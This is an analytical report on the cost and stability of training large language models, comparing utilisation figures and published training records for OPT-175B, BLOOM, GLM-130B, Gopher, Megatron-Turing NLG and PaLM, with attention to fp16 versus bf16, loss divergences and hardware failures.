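Model utilisation is a better guide to cost than hardware utilisation, because a team can raise its hardware utilisation by recomputing more without finishing the run any sooner. The 52% hardware utilisation that Narayanan and colleagues reported includes recomputation, so their model utilisation was only about 39%.

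In a 2022 paper, Nvidia also reduced the repeated work by recomputing only those activations that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic, and by dividing more of the rest among the chips. On 512 A100s, this cut the training step of a trillion-parameter model from 94 seconds to 71, and model utilisation reached 56.3%. Within about a year, better software had made the same chips roughly a third faster.

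### Speeds in full training runs

Teams that completed training runs reported somewhat lower speeds. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match GPT-3. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller model from EleutherAI, an independent research group. *BLOOM* (2022) gives a speed for the fastest configuration of the open model of the same name. Google reported both measures for PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022.

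| Run | Chips | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | Share of peak | Includes recomputation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100s | 24.6 of 125 | 20% | Not stated |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 A100s | 117 of 312 | 38% | Not stated |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | up to 147 of 312 | 47% | Probably |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | up to 156 of 312 | 50% | Not stated |
| PaLM | Google TPUs | – | 57.8% | Yes |
| PaLM | Google TPUs | – | 46.2% | No |

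OPT-175B's figure probably includes recomputation, because the usual total for the run, 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, is close to eight operations per parameter per token. If so, its model utilisation would be about 35% at most.

Utilisation has not risen steadily since then. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 56% on H100s. It also cites a practical limit for that chip of 794.5 trillion FLOP per second, against an advertised 989 trillion, so even pure matrix multiplication reaches only about 80% of the peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model utilisation of 21% on Nvidia's B300s, or 18% when the slow steps after restarts are included. Faster chips have done more than higher utilisation to speed up training. Even at 21% utilisation, a B300 runs at about 470 trillion FLOP per second, three times the best speed in the OPT-175B run.

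### Jones's price floor

These speeds provide a check on the floor of $25 per petaflop/s-day in *Are we in an AI overhang?*. Jones took a consumer graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, priced at $1,000 with an advertised speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, and spread its price over one year. That comes to about $22 per petaflop/s-day, close to his $25. The calculation leaves out the host, the network and the electricity.

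The computing for OPT-175B's final run cost perhaps $1.7 million. Dividing that by 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP gives about $340 per petaflop/s-day, nearly fourteen times the floor. The gap breaks down as follows:

| | Cost per petaflop/s-day |
|---|---|
| Consumer card at peak speed (Jones's floor) | $25 |
| A100 at peak speed | $160 |
| A100 at 47% of peak | $340 |
| The same, counting only useful arithmetic | $470 |

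Utilisation accounts for a factor of about 2.1, and the price of data-centre computing accounts for most of the rest, a factor of six or seven. If the chips ran at 147 trillion FLOP per second throughout, $1.7 million works out at about $2.10 per A100-hour, or $18,000 per chip per year. That is eighteen times the price of Jones's card for two and a half times the peak speed. Jones noticed this premium and blamed Nvidia's "monopolistic cloud contracts" for raising costs tenfold. But some of the money pays for things a large run needs, including more memory and fast links between chips.

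So the floor was far out of reach, mostly for reasons that better engineering could not fix. The hundredfold run would have cost about $9 million at $25, and $170 million at OPT-175B's cost. Even the higher figure is only a third of the $500 million that Jones's main argument assumed. The overhang claim never depended on reaching the floor, and by 2022 the price had fallen, which strengthened the claim.

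### From a few steps to a whole run

A speed test cannot detect a fault that appears once a week or a model that stops learning after a month. Problems can appear even at startup. Hugging Face reports that BLOOM's software hung when the team first ran it on all 48 hosts, although it had worked on fewer.

Total chip-hours show how much speed a team lost over a whole run. Training BLOOM on 366 billion tokens took 1.08 million chip-hours. If its engineers recomputed activations, as was usual for models of that size, the chips averaged about 132 trillion FLOP per second, or 85% of their best measured speed. A short speed test would therefore have predicted the run's total chip-hours fairly well.

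Measured speed would have been a much worse guide to the training time of OPT-175B. At 147 trillion FLOP per second each, 992 chips could have done all the arithmetic in 34 days, but the run took about two months. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. They also report that the loss diverged repeatedly, and that each time they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). Over the two months, the chips averaged only about 27% of their peak speed. At $2.10 per chip-hour, using 992 chips for that long would cost $3 million instead of $1.7 million. A run a hundred times larger would cost $300 million if it lost the same share of its time.

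## Meta's logbook of the OPT-175B run

Outsiders can trace much of the time that OPT-175B lost because Meta published the notes its engineers kept during the run. The company released them with the model in May 2022, as Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains, and they include a 114-page logbook. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier papers generally left out this kind of detail, probably because it was too expensive to test every change made during a run separately.

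Meta wanted to give outside researchers a model to study that roughly matched GPT-3 in size and performance. A run at GPT-3's scale can't reveal a limit on model size, but it shows how much trouble a capable company had a year and a half after GPT-3. Meta had experience with large models, having already trained a 13-billion-parameter model with the same general design and a 1.1-trillion-parameter sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

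### Five engineers and three months

Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, described the project in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2022. According to Teague's notes, *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that uninterrupted training would take 33 days, which left about two months to design and tune the model. Other counts of the team are higher, but still small for a machine of this size. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on the fast.ai course forum, mentions nine people working around the clock, and the paper has 19 authors.

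Meta rented the machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It had 1,024 A100s, and the run used 992 of them, on 124 hosts. That left four hosts, and Zhang said the team had learned to keep some chips in reserve to replace broken ones.

The engineers were also under pressure to keep the chips busy. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes their logbook reminder that idle hosts cost $2,500 an hour. For 1,024 chips, this is $2.44 per chip-hour, slightly more than the $2.10 implied by the usual $1.7 million estimate for the final run. At $2,500 an hour, a day spent on an unsuccessful experiment cost $60,000.

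Some of the software was also new. The team combined full sharding with tensor parallelism and did not use pipeline parallelism. Zhang and colleagues knew of no other open-source code that could train a model of this type and size on Nvidia GPUs this way.

### False starts in autumn 2021

The engineers first tested the code and several mixtures of training text on smaller models. Parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, tended to cause sudden jumps in gradient size in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the team removed those parts.

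Training the full-sized model went less smoothly. In the first month the team made about ten attempts and abandoned them all. It started with settings that had worked for another project in the same laboratory, then moved towards those OpenAI had published for GPT-3. It changed the weight decay, which pulls parameters gently towards zero, and the limit on the size of gradients. The engineers often tried a change and then reversed it.

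Meta's team eventually found a bug in the tensor parallelism code, so some of the earlier tuning runs had been wasted. A bug like this can make the results wrong without slowing the chips, so a speed test can miss it.

Run 11 was the first attempt meant to train to completion. The engineers soon saw major problems in the loss curves, so they stopped it and started run 12, which produced the finished model after many restarts. Around this time they replaced GeLU, the function that each layer applies between its matrix multiplications, with the simpler ReLU, and changed how the model represents the position of each token.

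The abstract of a later talk by Zhang, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, describes the experimentation for OPT-175B as "rather haphazard" and attributes this to a lack of computing time to test every choice. At NeurIPS, Zhang said that the engineers settled most questions by debating them. Smaller models were of limited help because many of the problems were hard to reproduce on them. Her abstract for a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, also lists the limits of small-scale experiments among the project's lessons.

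Meta's engineers had to solve some of their problems on the large machine, at $2,500 an hour, because cheap experiments had not predicted what the large model would do. If the experiments had predicted this, a team could have solved most of its problems before renting the machine. In a hundredfold run on a machine forty times larger, the same days of confusion would cost about $100,000 an hour.

### A divergence and its repair

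The main run began on 5 November 2021. It was to process 300 billion tokens in batches of about 2 million, or roughly 150,000 steps. Several times, the loss rose and did not come back down.

The chips stored the model's parameters in fp16, which cannot represent a number above 65,504 and rounds very small numbers to zero. Many gradients are small enough to round to zero. Engineers usually prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large factor, called the loss scale, before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same factor, which the software divides out before it updates the parameters.

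The software also adjusts the scale during training. If a number overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the scale, usually by half. After a long stretch without overflows, it raises the scale again. An occasional overflow therefore does no harm beyond the loss of one step.

When OPT-175B diverged, the loss scale fell to zero. Starting from a scale of 65,536, the software would have to halve it 17 times to bring it below 1. A scale below 1 means that numbers overflowed even without being magnified, and that the software is now shrinking the gradients, so more of the small ones round to zero. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the activations of the model's final layer grew sharply at the same times, but they report only a correlation and do not claim to know which came first.

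The engineers used this pattern to repair the run. When the loss diverged, they stopped training and looked for an earlier checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. They then lowered the learning rate and restarted from that checkpoint. If the loss fell again, the run continued, but the engineers lost all the work between the checkpoint and the divergence.

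They did this often enough to change the whole learning-rate schedule. The plan was for the rate to rise over the first 2,000 steps and then decline steadily to a tenth of its peak. In the actual run, they cut the rate by hand several times, which clearly affected the model's error on text held back from training.

Early in the run, the team also tightened the gradient clipping. Clipping limits the overall size of the gradient. If *g* is the list of all the gradients and its length ‖*g*‖ exceeds a threshold *c*, the software replaces it with

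*cg*/‖*g*‖,

which points in the same direction but has length *c*. The engineers lowered *c* from 1.0 to 0.3. A gradient of length 3 would previously have shrunk to a third of its size, and now shrank to a tenth. This reduces the influence of any single unusual batch, and Zhang and colleagues found that it helped.

Training without bf16, another 16-bit format that the A100 supports, may have made all of this harder. Bf16 covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers and so needs no loss scale. Zhang said at NeurIPS that not using it had been an oversight. Using bf16 would have removed one source of trouble, though the activations might have kept growing anyway.

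### The switch to plain SGD

The most drastic failed repair was a change of optimiser. The run used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with tiny gradients still moves a reasonable distance. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, lacks this correction and subtracts only the gradient multiplied by the learning rate.

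When the loss diverged again, the engineers tried to continue the run with an approximation of SGD, in what Teague's notes call a "side quest". The loss soon stopped improving, so they returned to AdamW. The model had improved very little for the compute time spent on the attempt.

Two other changes had better results. Resetting the loss scale by hand rescued the run from some divergences but not others, which suggests that the scale was often a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. Moving to a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software reduced activation growth and made training faster. The team could not know in advance which changes would work, and because it often made several in a short time, nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed.

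Size alone may not explain these divergences. The same team also trained a model with 66 billion parameters, which needed several restarts, and Zhang said it was even less stable than the one with 175 billion. If instability simply grew with size, the smaller model should have been more stable. But two models can't establish a rule, especially since they used different learning rates.

### Broken hosts

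Hardware faults were more frequent than divergences and easier to understand. A single faulty chip stopped the other 991.

The engineers call hosts "nodes" in the logbook, and a typical entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". The label appears to identify a particular restart within run 12, so they had probably gone through about fifty numbered versions by then. Other entries record a failure around step 1,950, a decision to swap out host 68, and the replacement of hosts 1 and 39 through the cloud provider's web interface.

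The software restarted the run automatically after some failures, but after others engineers had to step in. They paused the run, used diagnostic tests to find the faulty host, isolated and replaced it, and resumed from the last checkpoint. They had to find the faulty host because restarting on the same hosts could crash the run again.

Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 host replacements over two months, in a cluster of 124 hosts. They estimated 70 or more automatic restarts by subtracting the manual restarts from the host replacements, which assumes that each failure led to about one replacement. If engineers sometimes removed several hosts at once, the true number is lower.

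Renting the cluster added problems that Meta might have avoided by owning it. Zhang said the team had no access to parts of the hardware and software. One reader in nharada's Hacker News thread about the logbook quotes an entry in which the engineers complain that the provider accidentally deleted their entire cluster while trying to restock the spare hosts.

The failure rate was fairly ordinary. The run had about 105 failures in 60 days on 124 hosts, or 14 per thousand host-days. This is about twice the average that Kokolis and colleagues later found on the worse of two Meta clusters, although in some months that cluster's rate was higher than OPT-175B's. *Unicron* (2024), which describes a system for recovering from failures, gives one to seven failures a week for a typical group of 128 GPUs. OPT-175B had about 1.6 a week per 128 GPUs, close to the bottom of that range.

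### Lost time and its cost

The run ended on 6 January 2022, 63 calendar days after it began. Zhang has also said it lasted 56 days. The seven-day difference may be the time spent on run 11 before the team abandoned it, though this is a guess.

At the chips' best speed of 147 trillion FLOP per second, the arithmetic would take 34 days. By that measure, the team lost 22 days out of 56, or 29 out of 63. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the chips did not always run that fast. If they averaged 130 trillion while running, the arithmetic would take almost 39 days, and the loss would fall to 17 days out of 56.

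Other researchers have made their own estimates from the same records:

| Estimate | Days of training | Total days | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, shorter length | 34 | 56 | 39% |
| Peak speed, full calendar | 34 | 63 | 46% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36 | 54 | 33% |

The lowest figure comes from *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, which attributes 18 days to errors. This is quite plausible, because 36 days of training implies an average speed of 139 trillion FLOP per second, only 5% below the best speed the team reported.

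*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives a much higher figure, with 56% of the total time lost to failures. This is probably an accounting mistake. Losing 56% of a 56-day run would leave about 25 days of training, which is how long the chips would need at 147 trillion FLOP per second if they did only the six operations per parameter per token that training requires. But that speed probably includes recomputed activations. Counting this extra work in the speed but not in the total number of operations makes recomputation look like downtime. The survey also attributes all of the loss to failures, although divergences caused some of it.

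At $2,500 an hour, an ideal run of 34 days would have cost $2 million. The actual run cost $3.4 million if it lasted 56 days and $3.8 million if it lasted 63, so interruptions multiplied the bill by 1.6 to 1.9. Adding the false starts brings the total to three months of the whole cluster, or $5.4 million, which is 2.6 times the cost of an ideal run. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar multiplier of about two when they add test runs, smaller models and downtime to their estimate for the final run.

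A team that repeated all of Meta's mistakes at a hundred times the expense would spend about $540 million on the whole project, which is still within the range Jones allowed for.

The run strained the staff more than the budget. A few engineers spent much of each day watching loss curves, and someone had to be available at night and over the holidays to restart the run if it failed. But this labour cost little compared with the chips. Nine people for three months, at a generous half a million dollars a year each, would add about $1.1 million. It was harder for a company to hire a group that already knew what to do when the loss scale collapsed.

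The delay was also modest. The team had planned two months of slack, used all of it, and finished within about the three months Meta had given it. The troubles in the logbook delayed a model of GPT-3's size by weeks, whereas Jones's timetable allowed eighteen months.

### Whether the result equalled GPT-3

The resources Meta spent on this run would be misleading evidence if the resulting model were worse than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 16 standard language tasks. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, results varied so erratically with model size that the comparison meant little, probably because the test sets were small. OPT-175B's average across tasks followed GPT-3's. With one or more examples in the prompt, its average fell below GPT-3's, although the gap varied widely between tasks.

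People who used both models often complained that OPT-175B was much worse in practice than its scores suggested, and some preferred GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. One researcher who had used OPT-175B as his main example of a successful replication later said he would probably no longer classify it as one.

Such comparisons are not entirely fair to Meta. By 2022, OpenAI had changed the GPT-3 it offered to customers, so users were often comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the 2020 version. Zhang and colleagues also had trouble comparing the models, because they could not reproduce OpenAI's published results on one reading-comprehension test through OpenAI's own service. This suggests that the two teams had set up the test differently.

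If OPT-175B was worse, the engineering may be partly responsible. Lowering the learning rate kept the run going, but it may also have slowed the model's learning. Removing data linked to instability narrowed the range of text. Other possible explanations have nothing to do with unstable training. Meta's collection held only 180 billion tokens, so the model must have seen much of it more than once to reach 300 billion. Zhang and colleagues suspected that better and more varied data explained why Google's PaLM did well. Nobody retrained OPT-175B with a smooth run or different data to test these explanations.

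The cost estimates are therefore incomplete, because chip-hours don't show whether a team that used GPT-3's compute ended up with a less capable model than GPT-3. OPT-175B's shortfall looks small on the published tests, but it was considerable according to its users.

### The same failure rate on a larger machine

The cluster had 105 failures in 60 days, an average of one every 13.7 hours. If each host kept failing at the same rate, a cluster with 100 times as many hosts, or 12,400, would have a failure about every eight minutes. A cluster that size could do 100 times the arithmetic in the same 34 days. Doing that much arithmetic in three months would take 4,800 hosts, with a failure about every 21 minutes.

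Meta's team could not have run a 4,800-host machine the way it ran this one. Dividing the 22 lost days equally among the 105 failures gives five hours each. On a cluster of about 340 hosts, a failure would occur every five hours, so the run would make no progress. The true limit was higher, because divergences caused some of the lost time and an automatic restart presumably took much less time than a manual one. But no plausible correction raises the limit to 4,800 hosts.

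The manual work would have become impossible even sooner. Thirty-five manual restarts in two months is one every 41 hours. At the same rate per host, engineers running a 4,800-host cluster for three months would have had to find and remove a fault about once an hour and replace around 5,800 hosts in all.

Much of this ceiling came from engineers searching for faults by hand and replacing hosts through a web page, both of which software can do faster. The OPT-175B run doesn't show how long a company would have needed to write and test that software, because the team never had to run more than 124 hosts.

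Meta's later Llama 3 run had a lower failure rate per GPU. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives an average of one failure every three hours on 16,384 GPUs. At OPT-175B's rate per GPU, a run of that size would have had one every 50 minutes.

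## Other published records of large runs, from BLOOM to PaLM

OPT-175B was a single run by one team at Meta, which trained in fp16 on hosts it did not own. Several other groups trained models of more than 100 billion parameters between late 2020 and mid-2022. Comparing their records with Meta's helps separate the problems that come with size from those due to Meta's choices.

### BigScience's failed practice model

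BigScience was an open research collaboration founded by Hugging Face and French NLP researchers. It trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. In 2021, before starting on BLOOM, its engineers practised on a 104-billion-parameter model. BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* describes the model as a standard design with extra-wide layers, chosen "to learn how to deal with training instabilities".

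BigScience's launch script, *tr8-104B.slurm*, specifies a model with 64 layers and a hidden size of 11,600, trained on 128 hosts with four V100s each. V100s do not support bf16, so the engineers used fp16.

At first the model could not get past a few thousand steps. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, put this down to the initial weights, the random numbers that fill the model's matrices before training. (Stas Bekman led the engineering of both BigScience runs.) If the weights have a standard deviation of *σ* and a layer is *h* numbers wide, each output is a sum of *h* products, so it is roughly *σ*√*h* times as large as the inputs. Nvidia's software set *σ* to 0.02 by default, which makes this factor about 2.2 at a width of 11,600. The engineers switched to

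*σ* = √(2/(5*h*)),

which keeps the factor at about 0.63 for any width. For this model it gives 0.0059, less than a third of the default.

The run got further but still diverged, and the engineers went through a long list of other remedies:

- They normalised the output of the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This made training much more stable, but *BLOOM* reports that it also makes a model worse at tasks it has seen no examples of.
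- They halved the learning rate, which helped until a huge spike around step 11,500. The loss took about 2,000 steps to recover.
- They went back to a checkpoint from before a spike and skipped the text that had preceded it. This sometimes worked, but rewinding usually just led to another failure later.
- They changed the random seed, which mostly moved the problem to a different point in the run.
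- They tried other settings for Adam, weight decay and gradient clipping, none of which helped.

The engineers gave up after several months, and Hugging Face calls the result "a complete failure". It advises against training huge models in fp16.

That advice is too strong, because OpenAI had almost certainly trained GPT-3 in fp16. A V100 can do only about 16 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion on each chip, so most of the arithmetic must have been 16-bit, which on a V100 means fp16. OpenAI had therefore succeeded with a larger model in the same format and on the same type of chip at least a year before BigScience failed.

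The practice model's extra-wide layers are not a good explanation for the failure either, because BLOOM trained smoothly with an even higher ratio of width to number of layers. The ratio was 128 for GPT-3, 181 for the practice model and 205 for BLOOM.

### BLOOM in bf16

BLOOM's training started on 11 March 2022 (BigScience, 2022). This time the team had A100s and could use bf16, which avoids fp16's overflows but keeps only two or three significant digits. To stop rounding errors from building up, the software had to add up the gradients of successive micro-batches in 32-bit numbers. Microsoft's Olatunji Ruwase wrote an optimiser that did this, and the team was still fixing bugs in it shortly before the run.

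BLOOM's loss spiked once in three and a half months of training and quickly recovered. Bekman and Foreman write that BLOOM had "no stability issues", so they presumably did not count a spike that went away by itself.

The team credits bf16 for most of the improvement, but it had also changed several other things. It used a still stricter rule for the initial weights, √(1/(3*h*)), which gave 0.0048, changed how the model represents token positions, and trained on different text. It also kept the normalised embedding layer. *BLOOM* concedes that bf16 may have made this normalisation unnecessary, in which case the model lost some performance for no benefit, but nobody could afford to train it again without the normalisation.

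BigScience trained five smaller versions of BLOOM, with between 0.56 and 7.1 billion parameters, in fp16 and used a different number format only for the full-size model. The choice of format therefore seems to matter much more in large models.

Hardware caused less trouble than it had for Meta. The run used 48 hosts, with four more in reserve, and one or two GPUs failed each week. That is 3 to 6 failures per thousand host-days, compared with about 14 for OPT-175B. Part of the gap may be due to counting, since Meta's figure is based on host replacements and BigScience's on broken GPUs. The software saved a checkpoint every three hours and moved to a spare host automatically, so the run lost an average of an hour and a half of work per failure, or only 1 or 2% of its time in total. A bug in PyTorch, the framework underneath the training code, and a shortage of disk space caused longer stoppages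 of 5 to 10 hours at a time.

The run's chip-hours equal 117 days on 384 chips. That is slightly longer than the three and a half months the team reports, so the chip-hours must include nearly all the downtime. The chips averaged about 85% of their best speed over that time, so interruptions and slow periods together multiplied the chip-hours needed by about 1.2, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for OPT-175B.

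BLOOM's practice of saving a checkpoint every three hours would not have worked for a run a hundred times larger, on 4,800 hosts. At BLOOM's failure rate per host, a run that size would break down every 50 to 100 minutes and would seldom reach its next checkpoint. The engineers would have had to save far more often.

Most of the time, one person watched the run, and because the staff were spread between Europe and western Canada, nobody had to carry a pager. Hugging Face describes the two months before the run as much harder than the run itself. The team got access to the A100s at the last moment. To stop the software from hanging on all 48 hosts, they had to split the optimiser's parameters into smaller groups and make the chips start their operations one at a time. The job scheduler let only the person who had started a job stop it, so the engineers built a workaround that let a colleague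 do it.

The practice runs were expensive too. *BLOOM* estimates that the final run produced 37% of the project's carbon emissions from computing, and that other training runs and testing produced the rest. If cost was proportional to emissions, the whole project cost about 2.7 times as much as the final run. Zhang and colleagues put the equivalent figure for OPT-175B at about two.

### GLM-130B and the choice to stay with fp16

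Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Zhipu.AI, a start-up, trained GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model, from 6 May to 3 July 2022. They had 96 hosts with eight A100s each, so they could have used bf16, but chose fp16. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *GLM-130B* that bf16 took about 15% more memory in their tests, and that they wanted the model to run on older chips such as the V100.

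The GLM-130B team made more than 30 failed trials at this scale. Tsinghua KEG, the research group that led the project, admitted in its blog post *GLM-130B* that the team "significantly underestimated the technical difficulties" when it started in January, expecting the work to resemble training a model of 10 billion parameters.

Many of the difficulties were unrelated to number formats. In one trial, the model diverged after a week because pipeline stages had shuffled the data differently, so it was learning to match passages with the wrong answers. The software also failed to record the position in the training text properly, so runs could not resume correctly from a checkpoint. Hosts failed so often that the team began testing them with a standard benchmark before each run.

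In March, while borrowing time on several machines, the team also ran into the batch-size limit. The chips had so little memory that the model needed many pipeline stages, and keeping those stages busy took batches of up to 12,000 passages. With batches that large, the model learned less well. If each passage had the usual 2,048 tokens, the largest batches held about 25 million tokens. The formula for the critical batch size gives only about 6.5 million for a run of this length. In the final run, the team used batches of 4,224 passages, or 8.7 million tokens.

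The researchers' main remedy for instability came from watching the size of the gradients. They noticed that a collapse usually followed a few steps after a sudden jump in gradient size, and that the jump usually came from the embedding layer. Early in training, this layer's gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. The team therefore replaced the embedding *E* in each forward pass with

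*αE* + (1 − *α*)*E*′,

where *E*′ is a copy of *E* that the backward pass treats as a constant. The two copies are equal, so the output does not change, but the gradient shrinks to *α* times its normal size. In tests with *α* = 0.1, most of the spikes disappeared, and the calculation took almost no extra time. The final run still diverged three times in its later stages. Each time, shrinking the gradient further helped.

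It is hard to tell how much this trick helped. The paper also credits DeepNorm, a different way of normalising each layer. But a timeline in its appendix notes that the model still diverged with DeepNorm, and that the team succeeded when it computed one step of the attention layers in 32-bit numbers. The timeline also lists lowering the learning rate and skipping batches as "sometimes useful". Engineers at Meta and BigScience had much the same experience with both.

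Zeng and colleagues write that hardware failures interrupted the final run many times, but they do not give a number. Their other figures put a rough limit on the time lost to these failures. At the model utilisation of 32.5%, training on 400 billion tokens would take about 46 days. The run took 58 days, so the team lost about a fifth of its time, and the cost multiplier was about 1.25.

A smooth run did not guarantee a better model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GLM-130B scored 80.2%, GPT-3 76.2% and BLOOM about 67%. The comparison is unfair to BLOOM, whose training was divided among 46 human languages, but the scores are still a reason not to judge how well a run went by its number of spikes.

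### Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM

The companies behind three larger models published papers about them but no logs. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, in bf16 on 4,096 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Its paper contains little about instability except that DeepMind clipped gradients at 0.25, instead of the usual 1.0, to make training more stable. Meta later settled on nearly the same value for OPT-175B.

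Nvidia and Microsoft trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on A100s in bf16. BigScience took its stricter rule for initial weights from Megatron-Turing. The model's layers are 20,480 numbers wide, so the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.004, a fifth of the default in Nvidia's software. According to Hugging Face, engineers from both companies warned BigScience against fp16 after this run.

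Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, is the most informative of the three. Google trained it on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, and the loss spiked about 20 times despite gradient clipping. The spikes came at irregular intervals, some late in the run, and did not occur in the smaller PaLM models. Overflow in fp16 cannot explain them, because the run used bf16.

The engineers dealt with each spike by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it began and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches. They then tested whether the skipped text was to blame by training on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and no spike appeared. The spikes therefore came from what Bekman and Foreman call a bad combination of a batch and the state of the model's parameters, not from the text alone. Google did not look for a more principled remedy because experiments on a model of this size cost too much.

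The crude remedy wasted little computation, however. If each spike wasted 600 steps, counting the 100 repeated steps and another 500 before someone intervened, 20 spikes would have wasted 12,000 steps, or roughly 5% of the run's total of about 255,000.

### Number format, hardware and size

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Chips | Format | Instability | Failures per thousand host-days | Main remedies |
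|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience practice model | 104 | 512 V100s | fp16 | Diverged until abandoned | Not published | Smaller initial weights, normalised embedding |
| GLM-130B | 130 | 768 A100s | fp16 | Three late divergences | "Numerous" failures | Smaller embedding gradient, some 32-bit arithmetic |
| OPT-175B | 175 | 992 A100s | fp16 | Repeated divergences | About 14 | Lower learning rate, tighter clipping |
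| BLOOM | 176 | 384 A100s | bf16 | One spike | 3–6 | None during the run |
| Gopher | 280 | 4,096 TPU v3s | bf16 | No count published | Not published | Tighter clipping |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | A100s | bf16 | No count published | Not published | Smaller initial weights |
| PaLM | 540 | 6,144 TPU v4s | bf16 | About 20 spikes | Not published | Restarting and skipping batches |

Among the four models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, instability correlates much more closely with number format than with size. The smallest failed completely in fp16, while the largest trained with almost no trouble in bf16. The sample is only four runs by three teams, which also differed in software, data and experience. Still, OPT-175B's repeated divergences were probably not a normal part of training a model of that size.

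Size does seem to matter at larger scales, since PaLM's spikes appeared only in the largest model. But Marin, an open project, later had repeated spikes in a model of only 32 billion parameters, which recovered quickly from most of them.

Only some chips support bf16, so the format also affects Jones's timetable. His estimate assumed V100s, which do not support it. A company that bought them in July 2020 would have had to make fp16 work on a model much larger than GPT-3, which may have been difficult even for OpenAI. Google's TPUs already supported bf16, as did Nvidia's A100, which had just come out. For a company with access to either, the main difficulty was knowing to choose bf16.

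The share of time lost also varied, from about 15% for BLOOM and 20% for GLM-130B to between 39 and 46% for OPT-175B. Meta had the most hosts of the three, but that does not explain why each of its hosts failed more often. A computing centre's administrators replaced BigScience's broken chips, whereas Meta's engineers had to work through a cloud provider.

The compute-optimal version of the hundredfold run, with a hundred times GPT-3's compute, would have about 510 billion parameters, slightly fewer than PaLM, but would train on about 13 times as much text. If spikes kept occurring at the same rate per token as in PaLM's training, engineers would face about 260 of them. Handling them would be tedious, but the share of time lost would stay near 5%. The alternative version, with 17.5 trillion parameters, would be more than 30 times the size of PaLM, and none of these records can show whether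 skipping batches would still work at that size.

### Runs that nobody published

All but one of these records describe a finished model. Companies have good reasons to publish successful runs and few to publish runs they abandoned after spending millions, so the published record probably makes large runs look easier than they were. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists every public training log its compilers knew of, only six in total, four of them for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

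The only failure on the list is BigScience's practice model. Outsiders know about it because BigScience uploaded its logs every hour during training, before anyone knew how the run would end. It did this for two models of more than 100 billion parameters, and one of them failed. Two runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but BigScience did not choose which runs to publish based on how they turned out.

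The successful projects also had failed attempts. Meta abandoned about ten before run 11 and then run 11 itself, and the Tsinghua team had more than 30 failed trials. With BigScience's practice model, the total is more than 40 abandoned attempts at this scale for three finished models. Most of the attempts were short, so the ratio exaggerates the resources lost, but a paper that described only the final run would omit them all.

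The bias is most serious when asking whether model size had a ceiling. If a company had tried to train an ordinary model with five trillion parameters in 2021, watched it diverge for three months and quietly stopped, outsiders would not know it had tried. The absence of published failures above 540 billion parameters is therefore very weak evidence that there was no ceiling above that size.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the groups that published logs were mostly newcomers to models of this size and made mistakes that a more experienced team might have avoided. When the Tsinghua researchers looked for advice in December 2021, they found little public information about how OpenAI and DeepMind had trained their models or what had gone wrong. For the overhang claim to hold, only one organisation had to be capable, and in 2020 the obvious candidate was OpenAI. Zeng and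 colleagues had to list GPT-3's method as "undisclosed" in a table comparing how teams stabilised their models.

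## Experiments on why large runs become unstable

Large runs make poor experiments because it is usually too expensive to find out which of many changes worked. Researchers have since looked for causes by recording large runs in more detail and by reproducing the same faults in small models. If instability is a barrier that grows with model size, it could limit how large useful models can get. But if it comes from particular faults that also occur in small models, a company could have found and fixed them cheaply, and not knowing about them would only have caused a delay.

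### Numbers outside the range of fp16

The simplest cause of instability is the limited range of fp16, which covers only about twelve orders of magnitude, from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 65,504. Loss scaling, which OPT-175B relied on, shifts the range of gradients that fp16 can represent but doesn't widen it. With a loss scale of 65,536, gradients as small as 10⁻¹² survive, but any gradient of 1 or more overflows. If the gradients in one layer grow enough to overflow, the software has to lower the scale for the whole model, and the smallest gradients in other layers round to zero.

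Loss scaling also has no effect on the forward pass, where an activation above 65,504 overflows whatever the loss scale. This may be why resetting the scale fixed some of OPT-175B's divergences but not others.

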